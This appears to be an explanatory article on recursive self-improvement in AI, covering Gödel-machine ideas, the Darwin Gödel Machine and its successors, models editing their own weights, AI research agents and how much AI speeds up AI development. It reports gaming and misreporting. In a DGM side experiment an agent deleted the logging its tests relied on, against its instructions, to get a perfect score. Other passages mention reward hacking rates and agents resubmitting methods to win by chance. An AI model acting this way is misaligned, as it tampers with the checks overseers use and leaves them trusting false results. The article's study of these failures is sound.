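The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber therefore argues in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) that an accepted rewrite is globally optimal. The rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms and the utility function. This optimality doesn't guarantee condition 3, because the best rewrite might delete the proof searcher.

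Nobody has built a practical Gödel machine, partly because its axioms would have to be sufficient to prove, for example, whether a coding agent will fix more bugs with a new search tool. That depends on how a language model with billions of weights behaves when given the tool, which engineers can't derive from a formal description.

The search can also take too long. The searcher can use a method devised by Leonid Levin, which gives a program of $l$ bits about $2^{-l}$ of the running time. If the shortest program that outputs the right proof has 100 bits, about as many as twelve typed characters, the search needs around $2^{100}$, or $1.3 \times 10^{30}$, steps. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would take 40,000 years.

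Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber's machine, which rewrites itself only when it can prove the rewrite is useful, could therefore miss some useful rewrites forever. Schmidhuber answers that if no rewrite is provably useful, "humans will not find one either". This holds only for humans who insist on proof. Engineers adopt changes because they work in tests, and most of machine learning developed that way.

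### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system, the DGM, edits a coding agent's scaffold, meaning the code, prompts and tools around a language model. The model, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stays frozen. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
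2. A language model studies the parent's test logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The DGM tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The agent joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score and less likely if it already has many children. As a simplified example, suppose the chance is proportional to the score divided by one plus the number of children. An agent with a score of 50% and nine children has a weight of 0.05, while one with a score of 30% and no children has a weight of 0.30, making it six times as likely to be picked.

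After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from Python projects, had risen from 20% to 50%. A separate run raised the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file, to replace exact strings, and to write several solutions and have a language model choose one. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

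On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose by 16.5 points, compared with 24 points (from 14.0% to 38.0%) on the 50 tasks that guided the search. The scaffold also worked with another model. Without further search, the best SWE-bench agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%.

The evidence for condition 3 comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system. When the original agent wrote every change, the scores improved early, then levelled off well below the DGM's. Both versions used the same frozen model, so the improved agents seem to have been better at modifying agents. In another ablation, each new agent replaced the last one, and a single bad change held back the agents that came after it.

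The DGM also showed how testing can fail where proof would not. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. The check relied on markers in the logs that recorded when an agent used a tool. One agent removed the code that logged the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and got a perfect score without fixing the fault. The researchers could trace the change because the archive keeps every version of the code.

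An agent's own score also imperfectly predicts how good its descendants will be. Suppose agent A scores 40% and its children about 31%, while agent B scores 35% and its children about 44%. A search guided by individual scores favours A, although B is the more promising parent. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) presents the Huxley-Gödel Machine as a successor to the DGM. That machine rates each agent by its clade, meaning the agent together with its descendants.

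### Editing the editor

Automated Design of Agentic Systems, or ADAS, came shortly before the DGM. In this 2024 system, a meta-agent writes new agents as code, tests them, and uses the results to design the next ones. The meta-agent itself stays fixed, so ADAS does not meet condition 1.

The DGM partly shares this limit, because people wrote the procedure that turns test logs into a proposal, and the agents can't change it. This matters less for coding agents, since editing an agent is itself a coding task. But getting better at writing poetry doesn't make an agent better at editing its own code.

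*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the agent that does the task and the meta-agent that makes the changes in one program. The meta-agent can rewrite both itself and the task agent. The researchers tried this on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and on writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

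| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0 | 0 |
| DGM with its proposal step rewritten by hand for each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Fixed meta-agent, as in ADAS | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, but they did not need to be adapted by hand. The zeros for paper review make the progress look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain came from fixing the format.

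The team also tested condition 3 almost exactly as defined above. Their measure, imp@k, is the gain a fixed meta-agent achieves when it can generate up to $k$ new agents from a given starting agent. They used a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and set $k$ to 50. The original meta-agent had a median gain of zero, while meta-agents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards achieved large gains. The evolved meta-agents had acquired, among other things, a persistent memory and a way to track performance across versions.

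This is the best evidence so far that a system has become better at improving agents in general. However, the starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so a meta-agent that had only learned to fix formats would have an advantage. People also controlled the language model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the selection of parents. Zhang and colleagues say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

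### A research agent that rewrites research agents

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that edits agents that do machine-learning research. The system ran for eight days and proposed 99 rewrites. It graded each new agent on hidden data from a set of research tasks and accepted seven rewrites, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company Weco had developed by hand over two years scored 0.749.

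The final agent matched or beat Weco's agent on four benchmarks that were not used in the search, including one on weather forecasting. On a further set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended job better) fell from 55% to 32%. The rate for Weco's agent was 39%.

Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each rewrite modifies the most recently accepted agent. But the main run doesn't meet condition 3, because Weco's hand-built agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting, while the agents it changed ran on the weaker Gemini 3 Flash. When the team had one of the discovered agents do the rewriting instead, it produced further accepted improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at rewriting than Weco's agent.

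### Is a system with a frozen model improving itself?

In all these systems, the language model does most of the reasoning, and it stays the same. One could therefore object that the DGM improved its tools rather than itself.

Whether the Darwin Gödel Machine improves itself depends on what counts as the system. Its agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, and changes to the scaffold raised the score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50% with the same model. The agents keep their changes and use them when making the next ones, so they improve themselves if the system includes the scaffold, but the language model itself does not improve.

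The objection is right that there is a limit. For a given model and a fixed budget per task, there is a best possible scaffold, and the gains have to shrink as the search approaches it. A system that also changes its weights could improve beyond that limit.

### Models that change their own weights

In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues published SEAL, short for self-adapting language models, in which a model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model writes statements that follow from it, and ordinary training on these statements then changes the model's weights. An outer loop of reinforcement learning rewards statements that help the model answer questions about the passage without seeing it. After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the model answered 47.0% of questions about new passages correctly, compared with 39.7% when it trained on statements it had written before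 reinforcement learning.

SEAL gets better at writing its own lessons because the outer loop trains it to do so, but it mostly doesn't retain what it learns from each passage. In the main experiments, the system discards the adapted weights after each test. When the researchers kept the weights and moved on to more passages, the model gradually forgot the earlier ones.

Gradient descent still calculates every change to the weights in SEAL. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, removed it. Their model, Qwen3.8-27B, answers 500 mathematics problems four times each. In eight separate sessions, it then examines its answers and activations and writes a program that edits its weights. One such program finds the direction $u$ in which a layer's activations differ most between wrong and right answers, on average, and weakens the layer's output $W$ along it:

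$$W \leftarrow W - \alpha\, u u^\top W$$

When $u$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a layer output of (4, 3) becomes (2, 3). The best of the eight edits becomes permanent if it raises the score on 500 hidden problems, and the edited model then writes the next round's edits.

Over five rounds, the gains were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 percentage points. Each score was based on four answers to each of 500 problems, so the third edit won by two answers out of 2,000. The total gain was 2.5 points on the hidden problems used to choose the edits, but 1.45 on 500 others. Such a gap is expected when eight candidates compete on the same problems every round.

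This loop clearly meets the first two conditions. As evidence for the third, Zhang and Li point out that edited models kept finding improvements. But the original model might have found them too, and Zhang and Li report no comparison in which the original model wrote all the edits.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with a similar method. A 27-billion-weight model could run code on its weights, read its activations and test an edit before submitting it. In eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew from the other five. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

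That edit added 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then hit the length limit. The original model often got stuck repeating itself until it reached that limit, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times. So the edit seems to have fixed this fault more than it improved the model's reasoning.

Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started again from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. No edited model edited itself, so the experiment doesn't meet conditions 2 and 3. Three unrelated edits would also have a one in six chance of coming out in rising order.

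Smaller models in the same family failed to improve themselves. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion broke itself in testing and withdrew its edits, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. A weaker model also did worse in STOP, a 2023 system in which a language model rewrites a scaffold, the program that improves other programs. The rewrites helped on average with GPT-4 and did harm with GPT-3.5. Repeating the loop makes results worse when a model is too weak to evaluate its own changes.

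In another experiment, Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix in a copy of the model with noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix and restored the copy's accuracy to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. The diagnosis is impressive, but the model partly repaired a copy rather than itself.

### Training runs and chips

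A system could also rewrite the process that trains it. Zhang and colleagues left this out of the DGM because training a large model takes so much computation, but they hoped its successors would do it. MetaRSI, a 2026 system, chooses training recipes for a model, but Zhang and Li note that it retrains from the same base model each time, so the weights don't accumulate improvements.

Designing better chips is an even less direct way for AI to improve itself. Huxiu reports OpenAI's claim that AI improved a combined measure of a chip design's power use, performance and area by up to about 14%. Before such a gain could help the system that made it, people would have to manufacture the chip, install it and train a new model on it. One round could take years, compared with an average of about four hours for the DGM.

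### Do the gains grow?

In the published runs, the gains mostly shrink as the runs go on. Zhang and Li's model gained 1.7 points from its edits in the first two rounds and 0.8 points in the next three. AIDE² accepted five rewrites in the first half of its run and two in the second.

Counting accepted rewrites can mislead, however. Suppose that all 100 agents in the AIDE² run, including the first, had been equally good and their grades had differed only by luck. The second agent would set a new record with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on, for an expected total of

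$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

The three runs by Srikanth and colleagues had seven, two and four accepted rewrites, an average of 4.3. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore not evidence of progress, and neither is their becoming rarer. The evidence that AIDE² improved its agents comes from benchmarks it hadn't used.

The gains have shrunk, so nobody has yet shown them speeding up. This doesn't rule out condition 3, since the easiest changes usually come first. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, "in limited settings", get better at producing the next ones. It finds no evidence of reliably accelerating improvement.

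### What checking costs

A system that can't prove its changes are improvements has to test every one, and the tests can take more computation than the work they are supposed to improve. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured this in *The RSI Tax* for agents that update their scaffold, skills or notes as they work through a series of tasks. In three elaborate methods, verification used 75% to 94% of the self-improvement tokens. Over a series of 89 tasks, one of these methods, EvoSkill, used 497 million tokens to retest old skills and 182 million to do the tasks.

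A much simpler method matched or beat the accuracy of the other three methods in all four settings, with 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. After failures, the model rewrites a single note of up to 2,048 tokens and reads it, untested, before later tasks. The savings in tokens are much clearer than the differences in accuracy, which were often tiny. In one setting, the note method scored 78.7% and Meta-Harness, the best of the other three there, scored 77.5%, a difference of one task out of 89.

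But methods that use many tokens up front are at a disadvantage when the series of tasks is short. In that same setting, Meta-Harness used 578 million tokens on improvement, then 30 million fewer than the note method on the tasks themselves. If it had then stopped updating and kept saving tokens at that rate, it would have broken even after about 1,700 tasks. A company that runs the same agent millions of times could easily pass that number.

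Another option is to test candidate agents less. Huxiu describes ELITE, a November 2026 system that compares the agents' code and merges compatible features without scoring the agents on tasks. It reportedly raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% but took almost nine times as long.

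## Can AI systems do AI research on their own?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors optimized scores that people had chosen. A researcher's job has more stages: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, designing and running an experiment, judging the result, and deciding what to do next. Tests of AI systems as researchers differ in which of these stages they leave to the AI.

| Task | Question | Hypothesis | Experiment | Judging the result | Next step |
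|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a published paper | People | People | AI | A checklist or the known result | AI |
| Raise a score | People | AI | AI | A program | AI, guided by the score |
| Answer an open question | People | AI | AI | AI during the work, experts at the end | AI, without a score |
| Write a paper on a broad topic | AI | AI | AI | AI during the work, reviewers at the end | AI, without a score |

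### Tasks with a clear score

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published the RE-Bench benchmark in November 2024. Its seven tasks include speeding up GPU code and predicting good settings for a large model from experiments on small ones. A starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. Human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, split over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. The agents tried ideas quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

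METR later used these tasks to measure time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's at 16 hours or more. Experts therefore probably no longer lead at eight hours, though this measurement didn't directly repeat the 2024 comparison.

OpenAI's MLE-bench, also from 2024, consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction models. An agent gets the data and the rules, trains models, and submits predictions, and a program compares its score with the human leaderboard. The best agent at launch, OpenAI's o1-preview in a scaffold called AIDE, earned at least a bronze medal in 16.9% of the contests. In early 2026, the developers of another agent, ML-Master 2.0, reported 56.4%. The contests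 are old, so newer models' training data may include the winning solutions.

PaperBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce machine-learning research. The agent reads one of 20 papers and has to write all the code and repeat the experiments, and a language model marks the work against a detailed checklist. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, doctoral-level researchers scored 41% after 48 hours. CORE-Bench is easier because the agent receives the original code and data. Anthropic reports that success on it rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

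Anthropic also runs its own test on every new model. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can. The faster version must still pass the original's tests for correct results. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up.

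If the original code took 100 minutes to run, the person's version would take 25 and Mythos Preview's just under two. The person would save 75 minutes and Mythos Preview about 98, a smaller gap than the speedup multiples suggest. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't carry over to real training runs. The comparison with the person on the same code is more informative, and Mythos Preview clearly did better.

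### Speed-running a small language model

The NanoGPT speed-run, which also led to Muon, is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as quickly as possible. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned the contest's history into 19 tasks. In each task, an agent received the training script for one record and had to reproduce the next improvement, with or without hints. The agents of the time struggled even when the hints described the improvement in detail.

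A year later, agents were setting records. Prime Intellect let two of them work on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time and mostly limits changes to the optimiser. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that, after the two agents had done about 10,000 training runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

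Those agents relied heavily on other contestants' submissions. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, Prime Intellect cut the agents off from the internet and launched 153 runs with 18 models. The agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, while the best claimed human result had fallen to 2,600. To claim a record, an agent had to run its training recipe eight times and reach the target on average, with a small margin to rule out luck.

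| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap closed | Agent time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |

The ranking is only approximate. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps, while Fable 5 led Opus 5 by 35. Prime Intellect usually continued only the best of at least three runs, and much of Fable 5's final lead came from a run three times as long.

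Most of the models had similar ideas but differed in how they tested them. The weaker ones dropped an idea after a single noisy run, or treated their own programming errors as evidence against it. Stronger ones repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Because GPUs aren't perfectly repeatable, the same script with the same random seed gives slightly different results each time. Prime Intellect deliberately didn't tell the agents this, but they discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs, and several then redesigned their experiments to account for it. So even a task with a clear score requires some judgement about evidence. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

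### The AI Scientist and its workshop paper

The AI Scientist was an early attempt to automate every stage of AI research. Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, published the first version in 2024 with Clune and other academics. A language model proposes ideas and searches the literature to see whether they are new. It then edits a working program supplied by people, runs the experiments, and writes a paper. A separate call to a language model reviews the paper. The second version (2025) needs no starting program. It keeps a tree of experiments, repairs those that crash, and extends the most promising.

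With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three papers from the second version to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One, which reported that a training technique did not help, scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as agreed in advance. *Nature* published an account of the system in 2026.

The accepted paper is weak evidence that the system does good research. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conferences do, and the team chose its three submissions from a larger set of generated papers. Even if each had only a 30% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would get in about 66% of the time. Reviewing is also very inconsistent. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, had separate committees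 review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun.

Joeran Beel and colleagues independently tested the first version and found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors and that it mistook well-known techniques for new ones. Current models write much better code, so the finding about coding errors is more outdated than the one about novelty.

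### Ideas that look better before anyone tries them

Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford tested research ideas both before and after they were carried out. In their first study, researchers in natural language processing rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas written by experts, without knowing which were which. In a follow-up, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, spending over 100 hours on average, and other experts reviewed the resulting papers. Scores for the model's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, and the model's advantage disappeared.

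The ideas came from a 2024 model, but the result also undermines any later study that only asks people to rate proposals. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) therefore tested every proposal. Six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each read seven new papers on language models. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments, gave the probability that each result would pass a threshold set in advance, and ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. A separate agent then ran every experiment, including those ranked last. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team.

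Other language models judged the results and rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of all the experiments that went beyond the paper in this way, whether or not they were sound. The agents also ranked their own proposals. Their top choice matched the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the agent had written down first.

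The judges may have shared the agents' blind spots, especially since two of the three were among the six models tested. Seven papers are also too few to detect a modest skill at ranking.

### Two unpublished questions

Kirgis and colleagues used what they call a shadow evaluation instead of anonymous review. An agent works on the main question of a good paper that isn't yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, then grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission.

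Two shadow evaluations used papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was whether researchers can split a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build an alarm for a certain type of prediction model. The alarm should sound when the model's accuracy drops on new, unlabelled data, but stay silent when the data change harmlessly.

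Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its use of language models, separate credit for graphics processors, and open access to the web. It did all the engineering without help, except with one bug in the scaffold. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised the project's collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix.

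The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agent working on personality traits settled on a method after five hours of exploration, though it had planned 42. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial data. It had about 100 hours left, but instead of trying a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no alarm based on the model's internals could beat simpler methods. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

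The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of trying a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. However, they didn't invent results, and they gave up attractive claims that their experiments contradicted.

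To check whether the scaffold was to blame, the team repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. This agent also made no new contribution. It found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly done without, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, most of it on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test its best one properly.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. The papers were still bad, but these factors may have influenced the explanation of why.

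### The automated alignment researchers

Agents have done far better on research problems where results can be scored. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the score, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

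Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods for a small model, tried them, and shared their results on a leaderboard for up to 48 hours. On each of three to five benchmarks, a method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

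$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. For shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63 but the geometric mean is 0.43, so neglecting one benchmark lowers the score a lot.

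For all ten behaviours, the top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. In some of them, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each took up to eight hours to write down a method for one of seven behaviours. The agents searched for an average of 6.4 hours, and their best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, which biases its score upwards (the winner's curse). Chen and colleagues decline to treat this as a direct comparison.

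A second experiment is harder to explain away. The team started 30 searches from the human ideas and let 30 others choose their own direction. The searches that started from human ideas did no better. Both groups had read the same survey of the literature and could abandon an idea that wasn't working. For problems like these, choosing the starting point seems to matter less than being able to test many methods quickly.

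### A lasting gap, or a matter of months?

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rejected papers and also ran the successful alignment searches. The clearest difference is that agents in the searches received a score after every attempt, so they could see whether they were making progress. The searches' scaffold may also have helped, since each attempt began with a fresh session and five agents could build on each other's work. In the shadow evaluations, by contrast, agents tended to lose track of their instructions over several days.

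The case that AI systems are months away from doing AI research on their own rests on how quickly they mastered scored tasks, and on early signs that their judgement is improving too. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude where the person had gone off in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the person's. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

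In these cases, the person had chosen badly. In 127 others, where the person's step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. With win rates of 64% in the first kind of case and 20% in the second, Mythos Preview would win more than half overall only if people chose badly more than 68% of the time. The test is therefore better evidence that newer models improve on older ones than that they have human-level judgement.

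Newer models may also be more inventive. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 got most of their gains by shortening the training schedule.

On the other side, GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of Opus 4.8's mistakes in a different scaffold, and Prime Intellect's 18 models produced no fundamentally new method. Even with models as recent as Astra, Kanke couldn't show that agents choose well among their own ideas. This gap in judgement may last because developers can train a model on millions of coding problems that a program marks in seconds, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and experts often disagree about it. Anthropic accepts that more computation and data might not give models the judgement of a great researcher,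 although it doesn't think progress is likely to stall.

AI reviewers could supply the missing training signal if they can recognise good research. Kirgis and colleagues found that theirs mostly rejected two weak papers, but point out that a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. One of the outside review tools recommended accepting early drafts. Kanke cites a finding that language models are strongly biased towards approving research proposals. Training against such a reviewer could produce papers that only look sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that agents' safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

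The published evidence doesn't settle how long the gap will last. Before the shadow evaluations, the collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a weak acceptance. If that had been right for each paper, two rejections would still have happened 49% of the time, while ten in a row would happen only about 3% of the time. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers, with newer models including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

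## How much AI speeds up AI development inside companies

At the companies that build the leading models, AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, and published figures for its effect vary widely. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and later that Claude led 26% of its AI research in August. By October, staff using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The figures differ partly because some of the evidence is weak and partly because they measure four different things.

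### Four quantities

The table describes an invented company in a single month.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code share | Share of new code that AI wrote | 90% |
| Research share | Share of research tasks that AI led | 25% |
| Uplift | Work a team gets done with AI, compared with the same team without it | 2.2 times |
| Acceleration | How fast new models improve, compared with an earlier period | 1.5 times |

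All four can be true at once. The uplift follows from Amdahl's formula, which engineers use to predict how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it. If AI makes a share $f$ of the work $s$ times as fast, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose a team used to spend 60 of every 100 hours on tasks that AI makes ten times as fast. Those tasks now take 6 hours and the other work still takes 40, so the speed-up is $1/(0.4+0.06)$, or about 2.2. Even if AI did its part instantly, the team would be only 2.5 times as fast. For the same reason, AlphaEvolve's much faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%.

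The formula is based on people keeping the same mix of work. In practice, they do more of the tasks that have become easier, such as running experiments and making charts. That extra work has some value, but usually less than the work they would have done anyway.

Uplift doesn't translate directly into acceleration, because progress also depends on the compute available for experiments and training. If, for example, progress were proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute, 2.2 times as much labour with the same compute would speed it up by a factor of $\sqrt{2.2}$, or about 1.5. Acceleration also compares two periods, so a company with the same large uplift in both years would not have accelerated.

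### Who wrote the code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. A year later, the company put the share at nearly half. Engineers reviewed the code in both cases. At Anthropic, Claude's share of the code rose from low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

None of these shares measures the time saved. An engineer may spend an hour specifying and checking a change that Claude writes in a minute. In an exchange about such figures, Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimated that even a 90% share would probably mean engineers were less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code. If a programmer still writes 100 important lines a day while AI adds 900 lines of minor scripts, AI's share is 90% but the important work goes no faster. The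 other party to the exchange objected that good organisations check code before merging it, so for the estimate to be right, the code's quality would have had to collapse, though code can pass every check and still be worth little.

The volume of code is somewhat more informative. Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code as they did before coding agents. The company calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. (The figure in that headline is higher than the 80% Anthropic gave for May.) Anthropic also found that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025.

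Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that an eightfold rise in code still implies an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. This could happen in a standard economic model where output is $C^a R^{1-a}$, with $C$ as coding, $R$ as everything else, and $a$ as the weight of coding in the job. Eight times as much code multiplies output by $8^a$, which is 2 if coding counts for a third of the job and 2.8 if it counts for half. But if half the new code is padding, useful code has risen only fourfold, and the multiplier when coding is a third of the job drops from 2 to 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

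### Who led the research

Anthropic's R&D automation index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledged in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. If those models give Claude too much credit, the level of the index would be too high, though the rise would be more reliable than the level if the error were the same every month.

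The index also doesn't show how much time Claude saved. If the work Claude led had previously taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of only $1/0.74$, or 1.35. Claude also helps with the other 74% in ways the index can't measure, so the true speed-up could be much larger.

OpenAI made a similar announcement in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This figure doesn't measure the time saved either,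 because a five-minute correction and two hours of repairs would both count as interventions. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and it says it is "making strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

### Developers who felt faster

The most direct way to measure how much AI speeds up work is to time people with and without it. METR did this in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks on projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

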